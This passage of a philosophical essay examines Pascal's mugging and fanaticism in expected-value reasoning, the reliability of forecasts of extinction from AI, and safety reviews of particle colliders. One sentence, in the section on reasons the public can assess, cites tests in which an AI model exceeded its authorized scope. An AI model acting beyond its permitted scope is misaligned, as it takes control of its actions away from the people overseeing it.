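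Robert Wiblin defends work on existential risk by comparing it to election volunteering in the blog post *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*. He puts the chance that a volunteer swings a presidential election at between one in 100,000 and one in 10 million. People may doubt that volunteering is worthwhile, but he has never heard anyone dismiss it for combining a low probability with a high payoff. He guesses that a talented person who devoted their life to averting a global catastrophe would have a chance only ten to a hundred times smaller, with a far larger payoff. Wiblin sees no point between these two cases at which people should stop trusting expected value.

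His argument works if the guess is roughly right, but he offers no evidence that it is. Elections are much better understood because they happen regularly and analysts can count the votes. Work on existential risk can also backfire, whereas a vote for a candidate can't reduce that candidate's total. When a commenter on *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* raised this about AI safety, Thornley agreed that people entering the field should also consider the chance that they cause a catastrophe. If someone has a three in a billion chance of preventing one and a two in a billion chance of causing one, the net benefit is only a third of what it would be without the chance of causing one.

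Thornley's argument that a high p(doom) doesn't settle the matter applies mainly to individuals. In reply to another comment, he accepts that if the risk from AI is high, a government probably has a substantial chance of averting it. He thinks the claim that one person has such a chance is far too doubtful to assume without saying so. As a reason for optimism, he says that most of his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. This is weak evidence, because billions of other people have similar connections and most have no noticeable influence on what presidents do.

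### A tiny chance and a tiny change

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out another difference between preventing extinction and the mugging. The mugger offers a minute chance of something that would otherwise be impossible, whereas a donation slightly raises the chance that humanity survives, which it may well do anyway.

He illustrates this with two choices. In the version below, a value of 1,000 could represent a long future for humanity, and a value of 1 could represent a smaller, certain benefit.

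| A tiny chance | 99.8% probability | 0.2% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | 0 | 1,000 |

| A tiny change | 49.9% probability | 50.1% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1,001 | 1 |
| Gamble | 0 | 1,000 |

The gamble raises the chance of the long future from zero to 0.2% in the first table, and from 49.9% to 50.1% in the second. Its expected value is higher by 1 in both cases (2 against 1, and 501 against 500). But no outcome in the second table is improbable, so a rule of ignoring improbable outcomes doesn't apply there.

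This doesn't answer the objection that acting on such small chances is fanatical. Tarsney himself expects anyone who finds the first gamble unreasonable to feel the same about the second. Thornley's coin-toss story supports him. It has the structure of the second table, since the chance of hell is already 50%, yet handing over the wallet still seems foolish.

Tarsney and Thornley disagree about how to describe such choices. Thornley focuses on the chance of making a difference. Tarsney thinks people should ultimately care about how well things turn out, whoever brings it about, so he describes the choice as a small shift in probability between two likely outcomes. A critic who wants to reject small reductions in existential risk therefore needs a rule that discounts small *changes* in probability, rather than small probabilities, and such a rule is much harder to defend.

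### The devil's 50,000 trades

Rejecting the mugger's reasoning also has troubling consequences. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. That seems a good trade. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and each further trade again multiplies the payoff by ten and the probability by 0.999.

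| Number of trades | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than one in 10²¹ |

After 50,000 trades the person almost certainly dies that night, so the last ticket looks much worse than the first, even though every trade looked like an improvement.

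Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory about the value of risky options must have one of three unattractive features:

- A *reckless* theory holds that any sure good, however large, is worth giving up for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough finite good. Other philosophers call nearly the same view fanaticism, which is now the more common name.
- A *timid* theory holds that at some point no increase in the payoff, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
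- A *non-transitive* theory allows A to be better than B, and B to be better than C, without A being better than C.

The argument starts with any sure payoff. If the theory is not timid, some larger payoff makes up for cutting the probability by a small fraction, such as 0.1%. An even larger payoff makes up for the next cut, and enough cuts bring the probability below any level, even one in 10¹⁰⁰. Each option in the series is better than the one before. If the theory is also transitive, the last option is better than the first, so the theory is reckless, meaning that it prefers a minute chance of an enormous payoff to the original sure thing.

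Few people want to give up transitivity. Someone who prefers each ticket to the previous one, but the first to the last, would pay a small fee for each trade and another to swap the last ticket for the first, and could repeat this until they ran out of money. Keeping transitivity leaves a choice between fanaticism and timidity.

The same problem arises with losses. A person who is timid about suffering would at some point accept vastly more of it to avoid a slight increase in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas find this even less plausible than timidity about happy years, since an extra year of suffering seems no less bad when it follows many others.

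### Putting a ceiling on value

One way to be timid is to hold that there is a limit to how good an outcome can be. Suppose that n years of happy life have a value of n ÷ (n + 100), which gets closer to 1 as n grows but never reaches it. A hundred years are worth 0.5, and a million years are worth 0.9999. The devil's first five trades raise the ticket's expected value to 0.9940. The sixth would lower it to 0.9939, so the person stops after five, with a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years.

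A ceiling of 1 on value protects against muggers because no promise can be worth more than that. Caution about risk doesn't protect people in the same way. Someone might square every probability before multiplying it by the value at stake, so that a one in a million chance counts as one in a trillion. A mugger can still win this person over by promising more than a trillion times the amount demanded.

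But a ceiling on the value of lives has strange results. Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle ticket with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. Someone proposes changing the prize so that a winning ticket has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1% chance of saving 999, which is surely better. A second change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the ticket has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody.

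On a theory that is timid about this case, the original raffle is no worse than the final one. If the theory is also transitive, it implies that at least one change along the way was not an improvement. For that change, on this theory, saving ten times as many people in 99 out of 100 winning cases doesn't compensate for saving one person fewer in the remaining case.

A ceiling on total value also makes the value of helping people depend on unrelated events. If enough good things had happened in distant galaxies, the total might already be close to the limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost nothing to it. Beckstead and Thomas reasonably find this hard to believe.

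A ceiling also doesn't always favour sure benefits over small reductions in existential risk. Tarsney considers someone who thinks humanity will probably survive and have a future close to the best possible. Saving one more life adds almost nothing to such a future, while extinction would lose most of the value there could be. This person may prefer a tiny reduction in extinction risk to saving one life for certain. A ceiling stops Bostrom from raising the stakes without limit by adding more galaxies, but it leaves a strong case for acting on a 1% risk.

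### Rounding small probabilities to zero

The other common proposal is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a 1714 letter, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have revived it. Hayden Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, sets out their main arguments and replies to them.

Smith argues that a practical rule must let people ignore outcomes whose probability is very close to zero, because everyone agrees that they may ignore outcomes with a probability of exactly zero, and they have limited time and can't calculate probabilities with perfect precision. Wilkinson answers that the new rule needs a margin of error too. If people may ignore anything below one in a million, the same reasoning lets them ignore anything below two in a million, then three, until they may ignore everything. He adds that the threshold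 in Smith's preferred version moves. When a choice has finitely many outcomes, the threshold is lower than the probability of the least likely one, so this version doesn't rule out fanaticism.

Monton argues from the fact that people live only once. Maximizing expected value works well over many repetitions, because good and bad luck average out, but nobody lives long enough to expect to win a one in a quadrillion gamble. Wilkinson thinks this may be right for someone concerned with their own life. But the state of the world depends on the choices of very many people, and over enough choices such gambles will succeed.

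How convincing that is depends on the probability. If 8 billion people each took an independent one in a billion chance of doing something very good, about eight would succeed. If each person instead took a thousand independent chances of one in 10²⁰, the probability that anyone would succeed would be less than one in 10 million. Wilkinson suggests that the universe may contain infinitely many decision-makers, but that is a lot to assume to justify a donation.

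#### Where does the cut-off fall?

Any fixed threshold has to separate the muggings from the ordinary small risks that people rightly take seriously.

| Case | Chance of making the difference | Ignored below one in a million? | Ignored below one in a trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A volunteer swings a presidential election (Wiblin) | One in 100,000 to one in 10 million | Sometimes | No |
| One of a million contributors prevents a catastrophe, in the earlier example | One in a billion | Yes | No |
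| A pint of beer saves humanity (Balfour) | One in a quadrillion | Yes | Yes |
| Bostrom's smallest reduction in risk | One in 10²⁰ | Yes | Yes |

Ignoring probabilities below one in a trillion would give the answers most people want, but that is the only reason to choose that threshold. Nothing changes there that would explain why a chance of 2 in a trillion should count in full and a chance of 0.5 in a trillion shouldn't count at all.

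The threshold also leads to different decisions depending on how people divide up the same risk. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and each of 100 people has a one in 10 million chance of preventing a disaster. Under this rule, each person should ignore the chance, even though the group has a combined chance of about one in 100,000 and should act on it. Wiblin considers this a decisive reason to look for a better solution to the mugging.

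Ignoring small probabilities causes the same problem when risks are repeated. If crossing a road without looking carries a two-in-a-million chance of serious injury, a person who ignores anything below one in 100,000 sees no reason to look. If they cross once a day for 50 years, their chance of being seriously injured at least once is about 3.6%. A government could likewise approve thousands of experiments one at a time, each with a negligible chance of catastrophe, and create a large risk overall.

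Outcomes can be divided too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that the devil offers a 50% chance of ten happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each very unlikely. If each way counts as a separate outcome, they all fall below the threshold, and ignoring them makes the offer worthless.

#### Ignoring only the extremes

A more careful version, tail discounting, avoids this last problem. It ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extremes at each end, up to a total probability of, say, 0.01%. Minor differences between outcomes no longer matter, because similar outcomes stay close together in the ranking. Beckstead and Thomas suggest using the extremes only to break ties.

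Tail discounting gives poor results for existential risk. If the risk of extinction is 1%, most of it lies outside the 0.01% tail that the rule ignores. A programme that lowers the risk from 1% to 0.999999% therefore counts in full, so the rule doesn't help critics who want to dismiss such tiny reductions. If the only danger is an asteroid with a one in a million chance of killing everyone, the whole risk falls inside the ignored tail. Removing that risk would then not be worth even a dollar, although it would save 8,000 lives in expectation.

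### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

Wilkinson concludes that people should accept fanaticism, though he accepts it is counterintuitive, because the alternatives are worse. In his example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research with a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. He thinks funding the research is better, and would be even if the malaria charity could save a billion people.

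Wilkinson doubts that people's intuitions about very small probabilities deserve much trust. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These are clearly mistakes, but they don't show that it's a mistake to disregard a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson's own arguments also rely on intuitions about unusual gambles.

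#### The Egyptology objection

His most distinctive argument adapts an objection from population ethics to the view, held by some philosophers, that outcomes should be judged by the average well-being of everyone who ever lives. On that view, whether it is good to have a child today depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Prospective parents would have to study Egyptology to make their decision, which seems absurd.

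Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism face a similar problem, which is easiest to see when value has a ceiling. Suppose that n million good lives have a value of n ÷ (n + 100), and that a government can either save 10 million people for certain or take a 10% chance of saving 200 million. For simplicity, this example leaves out everyone else.

1. If nobody in ancient Egypt had a good life, the sure option is worth 10 ÷ 110, or about 0.091. The gamble is worth 0.1 × 200 ÷ 300, or about 0.067. The government should save the 10 million.
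2. If 300 million ancient Egyptians had good lives, the total already stands at 300 ÷ 400, or 0.75. Saving 10 million raises it to 310 ÷ 410, a gain of about 0.006. The gamble has a 10% chance of raising it to 500 ÷ 600, which is an expected gain of about 0.008. The government should gamble.

A discovery about life under the pharaohs would therefore change what the government should do, although nothing it does can affect them.

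Some theories avoid this by requiring that a fixed amount of value in the past never changes the ranking of two options. Wilkinson shows that if such a theory rejects fanaticism, uncertainty about past value can still change the ranking. His argument needs only a weak principle called stochastic dominance, which says that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of total value and more likely to reach some level.

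Suppose someone would rather save one life for certain than take a one in 1,000 chance of saving any number of people. (A real threshold would be much lower, but these numbers are easier to follow.) Suppose they are also so uncertain about how much good there was in ancient Egypt that the total has at most about a one in 3,100 chance of falling within any given range one life wide. Now take a level of total value that Egypt alone has a 50% chance of reaching. Saving the one life brings the total up to that level only if Egypt falls short by less than one life, which has a chance of at most about one in 3,100. The gamble brings the total up to that level if Egypt falls short by any amount and the gamble succeeds, which has a chance of 0.5 × 0.001, or one in 2,000.

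The gamble is therefore more likely to reach that level. If the uncertainty has the right shape and the prize is large enough, the gamble is also more likely to reach every other level, so stochastic dominance favours it. But if the person knew exactly what had happened in Egypt, they would choose to save the one life.

Wilkinson finds a further problem, which he calls the Indology objection, after the study of ancient India. Suppose the uncertainty is about the Indus Valley civilization, and years of archaeology could resolve it. The person knows they will prefer the sure life whatever the archaeologists find, yet until the work is done they have to prefer the gamble.

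This strange position arises only if the uncertainty is extremely wide, with a substantial chance of values far from the middle. Wilkinson admits that people may know enough about ancient Egypt to rule out such wide uncertainty. He also cites Tarsney's argument that people should be this uncertain about the universe as a whole, because nobody knows how many inhabited planets it contains. If Tarsney is right, stochastic dominance would support many long shots with a chance of at least one in a billion, without any appeal to fanaticism. The conclusion would then depend on the moral value of life on planets nobody has observed.

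Fanaticism also has serious problems. Beckstead and Thomas argue that it conflicts with some very plausible dominance principles, and that fanatical theories prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite good. A government that followed such a theory would have to consider which policy was most likely to get people into heaven before considering which would prevent a pandemic. Wilkinson shows that rejecting fanaticism has serious problems too, and which problems are worse is a matter of judgement.

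### Tarsney's middle position

Tarsney agrees that anti-fanaticism is untenable, but he doesn't think this makes fanaticism true. He defines anti-fanaticism as the view that rationality *requires* people to give small probabilities only limited weight. To cover cases like preventing extinction, the view must also apply to small changes in probability. On this version, some sure improvement is always better than a sufficiently small shift in probability from a bad outcome to a good one, however much better the good outcome is.

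He shows that anyone who follows this rule can prefer every step in a series that ends in a certain loss. To keep the example short, the table uses four equally likely states of the world and a person who always prefers a sure gain of 1 to avoiding a 25% chance of a much larger loss.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After trade 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
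| After trade 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| After trade 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| After trade 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each trade adds 1 in every state and then takes away 5 in one of them. The person accepts all four trades and ends up with 4 for certain when they could have kept 5. They prefer 5 to 4, so their preferences are cyclic.

The same thing happens with chances much smaller than 25%. Someone who ignores changes of one in a million would accept a million trades, each offering a gain of 1 in return for a one in a million chance of losing 1,000,001. A society could do the same by repeatedly accepting a small convenience that made a catastrophe slightly more likely, until the catastrophe was certain.

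The proof assumes only that preferences shouldn't be circular, that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one for certain, and that every outcome could be at least slightly better. Tarsney thinks the first assumption is the easiest to give up. A person who ignored only changes in probability below one in 10¹⁵ would have to make at least 10¹⁵ trades to complete a circle, so nobody could exploit that person in practice. He still considers circular preferences a serious drawback.

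To turn this into an argument for fanaticism, Tarsney would have to assume that people must always either prefer one of two options or regard them as equally good. Even then, he could prove only a weak form of fanaticism, compatible with a ceiling on value. He is inclined to reject the assumption and recommends incomplete preferences, under which a person may have no settled view about whether a sure benefit is better or worse than a tiny reduction in existential risk.

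Such a person can avoid the circle by staying consistent with their past choices. At the start, they know only that 5 for certain is better than 4 for certain. Each time they accept one of the first three trades, they commit to ranking its result at least as high as what they started with. The fourth trade would leave them with 4, which they already rank below what they started with, so they refuse it.

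This policy rules out a certain loss but still allows a nearly certain one. With a million trades, a person who refused only the last would have a 999,999 in a million chance of ending up slightly worse off than at the start. Tarsney accepts that taking the policy this far might be unreasonable, but he doubts it would be irrational.

His proposal also gives little practical guidance. Under it, one donor may refuse a one in a billion chance of preventing extinction and another may accept it, and neither is making a mistake. An undecided donor needs some other reason to choose.

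## Can the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe be estimated well enough to guide policy?

A break-even probability helps only someone who can tell whether the actual probability is above or below it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton called the figure "not unreasonable" on British television. According to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, hardly any of the journalists covering the story asked where the figure came from.

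Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on these probabilities. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory or personal judgement, and that none of these works for AI.

### Past cases, theories and judgement

A reference class is a set of similar past cases that forecasters draw on, such as an insurer's records of house fires. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction from AI has no useful one. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it. Choosing a reference class always takes some judgement, so they regard the difference between AI extinction and other forecasting problems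 as one of degree, though a very large one.

Even thousands of past cases may not help if they were all much smaller than the catastrophe. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, which become rarer in a regular pattern as the death toll rises. Extending the pattern to an attack that kills everyone gives a chance of 3 in a billion over 50 years. But the pattern holds over only about three orders of magnitude in death toll, and the extrapolation covers another seven. If the frequency of attacks fell slightly faster at higher death tolls than the pattern implies, the chance could be 1,000 times lower.

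A reliable theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this works for asteroids, because physics lets astronomers extrapolate from small impacts to large ones. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers assume that human-level AI would need about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is weakly supported, and it doesn't help predict whether people could control such an AI.

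That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 forecasting tournament, estimates of the extinction risk from AI differed by a factor of at least 100. The wording of a question can make an even larger difference. titotal cites a survey in which 912 American college graduates gave a median estimate of 5% for human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers first gave examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to one in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. Most of these people evidently had no settled estimate. Specialists have thought about the question for longer, so the survey is weaker evidence about them.

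### Can a track record show whom to trust?

Forecasters can earn trust without explaining their methods if their earlier predictions were accurate. Two common scoring rules measure accuracy. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

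Neither rule is much use for judging forecasts of rare events. If an event doesn't happen, the Brier penalty is 0.0001 for a forecast of 1% and almost zero for a forecast of one in a million. To show how little this difference matters, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine events whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. One forecaster always reports the true probability, while a second also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%.

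1. The two forecasts differ only when the true probability is below 1%, which is the case for 1% of events.
2. On those events, the perfect forecaster's expected advantage is around 0.01 under the logarithmic score and 0.01², or 0.0001, under the Brier score.
3. Averaged over all events, the advantage is a hundred times smaller, or around one in 10,000 and one in a million.
4. After N events, luck typically changes a forecaster's average score by about √(0.1 ÷ N). For luck to matter less than the advantage, N has to be around 100 million (10⁸) under the logarithmic score and a trillion (10¹²) under the Brier score.

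Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks. However, their figures assume that the two forecasters being compared answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a probability below 1%, so a test of only rare events could be much shorter.

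Large exaggerations are easier to catch. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events, when the real chance of each is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if 1% were correct, there would be only about a 5% chance of none happening.

Skill at forecasting rare events is therefore measurable in principle, but a good record on rare political events would be little evidence of someone's ability to forecast extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if a forecaster with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens were about to land, without giving any evidence, nobody would believe it.

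They also suspect that the logarithmic score encourages high estimates, since a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. An unsure forecaster does best by reporting the average of the probabilities they consider possible. If 1% and one in a million seem equally plausible, the average is about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure but about 5,000 times the lower one. That average is also the right number for calculating expected deaths, so reporting it is not an error for cost-benefit analysis.

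### Reasons that the public can assess

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using these forecasts to justify coercion, but not to researchers or companies using them. They argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stopped companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, it would have to explain the decision to everyone who would have benefited from those models, and a forecaster's unexplained estimate of 10% would not be an adequate reason.

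This is a good argument against basing a ban on a survey average. It is less convincing against restrictions in general, because the people a dangerous technology might kill are also owed an explanation. A company's belief that its product is safe enough may be just as controversial as a forecaster's belief that it isn't. Governments can also give reasons that outsiders can check, such as tests in which a model exceeded its authorized scope.

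Narayanan and Kapoor do not seem to have changed their view. In September 2026, the list of their most important writing in *At a glance* still included the 2024 essay among the "foundational" ones. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe the outcome they consider typical without trying to quantify probabilities. Narayanan told Mounk that existential threats are among the "valid things to worry about", but that he expects AI's effects to take decades (*Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*).

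Their emphasis has moved from probability estimates to policies. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) accepts that precaution is sometimes warranted, but calls for stronger justification when a measure restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. A government can apply this standard without estimating the probability of extinction, but it still has to judge whether the danger is serious enough to meet it.

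### What are rough forecasts good for?

Defenders of forecasting reply that everyone who takes a position on AI policy is already making a judgement about probability. Someone who calls the risk "negligible" might mean 1% or one in a billion. If they give a number, other people can at least see what they are disagreeing with.

Stating beliefs as numbers can also expose inconsistencies between them, even when the true risk is unknown. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid. If they also think such an attack has a 1% chance of happening, their figures can't all be right. The attack scenario alone contributes 1% × 0.1%, or one in 100,000, which is ten times their total.

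Changes in a forecast can be informative too. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. Their forecast had risen to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. Commentators were giving contradictory predictions at the time. One success can't show that the forecasters were accurate in general, and they could learn from past invasions, whereas there are no past human extinctions to learn from. But a government could have used the rising forecast as a warning without knowing whether 34% had been exactly right.

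A forecast is harder to use if the forecaster doesn't state what they assume people will do about the danger. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of an asteroid that people would certainly deflect. The chance of an impact would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection mission. Climate scientists can compare a policy with a future in which nobody tries to cut emissions. AI has no such clear baseline, because companies need their products to follow instructions and would do some safety work even if they didn't care about extinction. Two people who both put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% may be assuming very different amounts of safety work.

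Forecasters can estimate the risk with a particular law and without it, and the difference between the two is the number needed for the break-even formula. That difference is probably even harder to judge than the overall risk, but the commenter goes too far in concluding that probabilities are useless for AI policy.

### Who bears the burden of proof?

Another reader of the essay asked whether uncertainty "cuts both ways". Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate that risk reliably, it's unclear how they can be confident about this. Anyone who rejects the earlier $10 billion programme because the danger is too unlikely must believe the probability is below 0.03%, and no reference class or theory supports that belief either.

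Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the two sides have different burdens, because people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify their estimates and answer concerns that those estimates are too high. Their essay therefore discusses why forecasters might overestimate the risk but not why they might underestimate it. That may be fair in a debate about whether to ban something, but it is a poor way to estimate the risk.

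In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) rejects the idea that doing nothing is a neutral default. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched in 1986 despite warnings from engineers, who had no large statistical trials to draw on. Price argues that when people have to choose, and doing nothing is one of the options, they have to work with rough and contested probabilities. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, similarly disputes the idea that policymakers can put "speculative" risks in a separate category.

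It seems reasonable to expect anyone who wants to impose a serious cost or danger on others to justify it. With AI, this applies both to regulators, who would impose costs on developers, and to developers, who may be exposing everyone else to a risk of death. A rule about the burden of proof therefore can't settle the dispute by itself, and both sides need at least a rough estimate of the danger.

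### How safe is safe enough for a particle collider?

In particle physics, the burden of proof fell on the people who wanted to run the experiment. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) started operating at Brookhaven in 2000, physicists reviewed whether it might destroy the Earth by creating a black hole, triggering the collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, or producing a dangerous strangelet. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, concluded that well-established physics firmly excluded all three and that there was no reason to delay.

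The strangelet scenario requires a chain of unlikely conditions. Strange matter has to be stable, some of it has to carry a negative charge, and the collider has to be able to create it. The resulting lump then has to survive being slowed down and start a runaway reaction with ordinary matter. Physicists had theoretical reasons to doubt the first three conditions. They also had observational evidence against the scenario, since cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it.

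A second group, Dar, De Rujula and Heinz, used the rate at which stars explode to calculate an upper limit on the risk. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, they concluded that RHIC was safe "beyond reasonable doubt". Their main limit was one in 500 million per year, the figure Posner used, or one in 50 million over ten years.

The physicist Adrian Kent accepted that the theoretical arguments might be convincing, but disputed that these limits were reassuring on their own. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he converted the limits into expected deaths among the 6 billion people then alive. Dar's limit allowed up to 120 expected deaths, and the Brookhaven group's most cautious limit, one in 100,000, allowed up to 60,000. Kent thought it clear that nobody would have authorized RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

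Kent also found mistakes in how the physicists described their results. Dar's group said its limit made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but at a risk of one in 500 million per year, the Earth would probably be destroyed within that time. In its first draft, the Brookhaven group said a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". It removed such claims after Kent's criticism and said it would not try to decide what level of risk was acceptable. Kent was troubled that the government had authorized the experiment based partly on the earlier draft.

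For comparison, he used British policy on nuclear waste, which allowed at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that might kill about five people. An accident that killed everyone would be roughly a billion times worse, so a consistent limit would be about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting future generations would lower it to about 10⁻²².

The comparison shows that the physicists were using a much looser standard than regulators did. It is a less convincing guide to what the limit should be, because the figure for nuclear waste was also partly a convention. Kent acknowledged that an experiment's benefits could justify a non-negligible risk, but said its supporters should then argue for it on those grounds. He recommended that institutions agree on acceptable limits in advance and consult experts with no stake in the experiment.

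The calculations gave an upper limit on the risk rather than an estimate of it, and Kent stressed that the true risk could be zero. His figure of 120 deaths was therefore a reason to be dissatisfied with the safety case, but not evidence that RHIC was dangerous.

Kent (2026) returned to the dispute more than two decades later in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, recalling that colleagues resisted even the elementary point that a risk depends on the size of the harm as well as its probability. He believes the same reassurances would meet much more opposition today. But he warns against being swayed too easily by large expected losses. He says people first need a credible lower limit on the probability, an upper limit on the impact, and a survey of other dangers that might deserve as much attention. The collider scenarios would fail the first requirement, because the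 lower limit on their probability is zero.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Scientists routinely dismiss a hypothesis that has a 1% chance of being true. But Kent pointed out in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that when the aim is to rule out a global catastrophe, even a one in a million chance of error is alarmingly high.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this into a formula. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the condition that its argument is sound. The argument might fail because of a wrong theory, a model that leaves something out or a slip in the arithmetic. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

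P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical line means "given that". Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion (10⁻⁹). The argument looks solid, but there is a one in a thousand chance that it is flawed, and in that case the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The total is:

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, almost entirely because the report might be wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) similarly concludes that the upper limit on the risk from CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) depends mostly on the chance of a flaw in the safety assessment.

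One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4–8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

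The collider reports had flaws as well. Five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument from the Earth's survival. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see the same evidence even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw didn't overturn the conclusion. Later work in string theory also undermined the original assumptions about why colliders could not create black holes, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016).

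#### How much difference does doubt make?

The formula has very different effects on small and large estimates.

| Reported risk | Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 0.01% | 0.01% | About one in 90 million |
| One in a billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | About one in a million |
| One in a billion | 1% | 1% | About one in 10,000 |
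| 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.99% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.1% | 5.05% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.1% | 1.09% |

Doubt raises very low estimates, because almost any alternative is higher, and usually lowers high estimates by much less. Someone who is 90% sure that the argument for a 10% risk is worthless, and who would put the risk at 0.1% without it, should still put the risk at about 1%. To conclude that the risk is negligible, a sceptic needs positive reasons to think that the catastrophe is very unlikely, as well as criticisms of the people who think it is likely.

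Narayanan and Kapoor object that a model can't be used to estimate the probability that it is itself wrong, so the adjusted figures are guesses. They are right, and the top half of the table shows how much the guesses matter. But omitting the adjustment means guessing that the report can't be wrong, which is worse. Ord and colleagues also apply the test to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that their method is mistaken and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the overall risk is still about one in 10 million.

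The hardest number to choose is the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. In an example about the LHC, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. Expected deaths then stay within that limit only if the probability of catastrophe given a flawed argument is below 0.15%, and they think it would be overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument.

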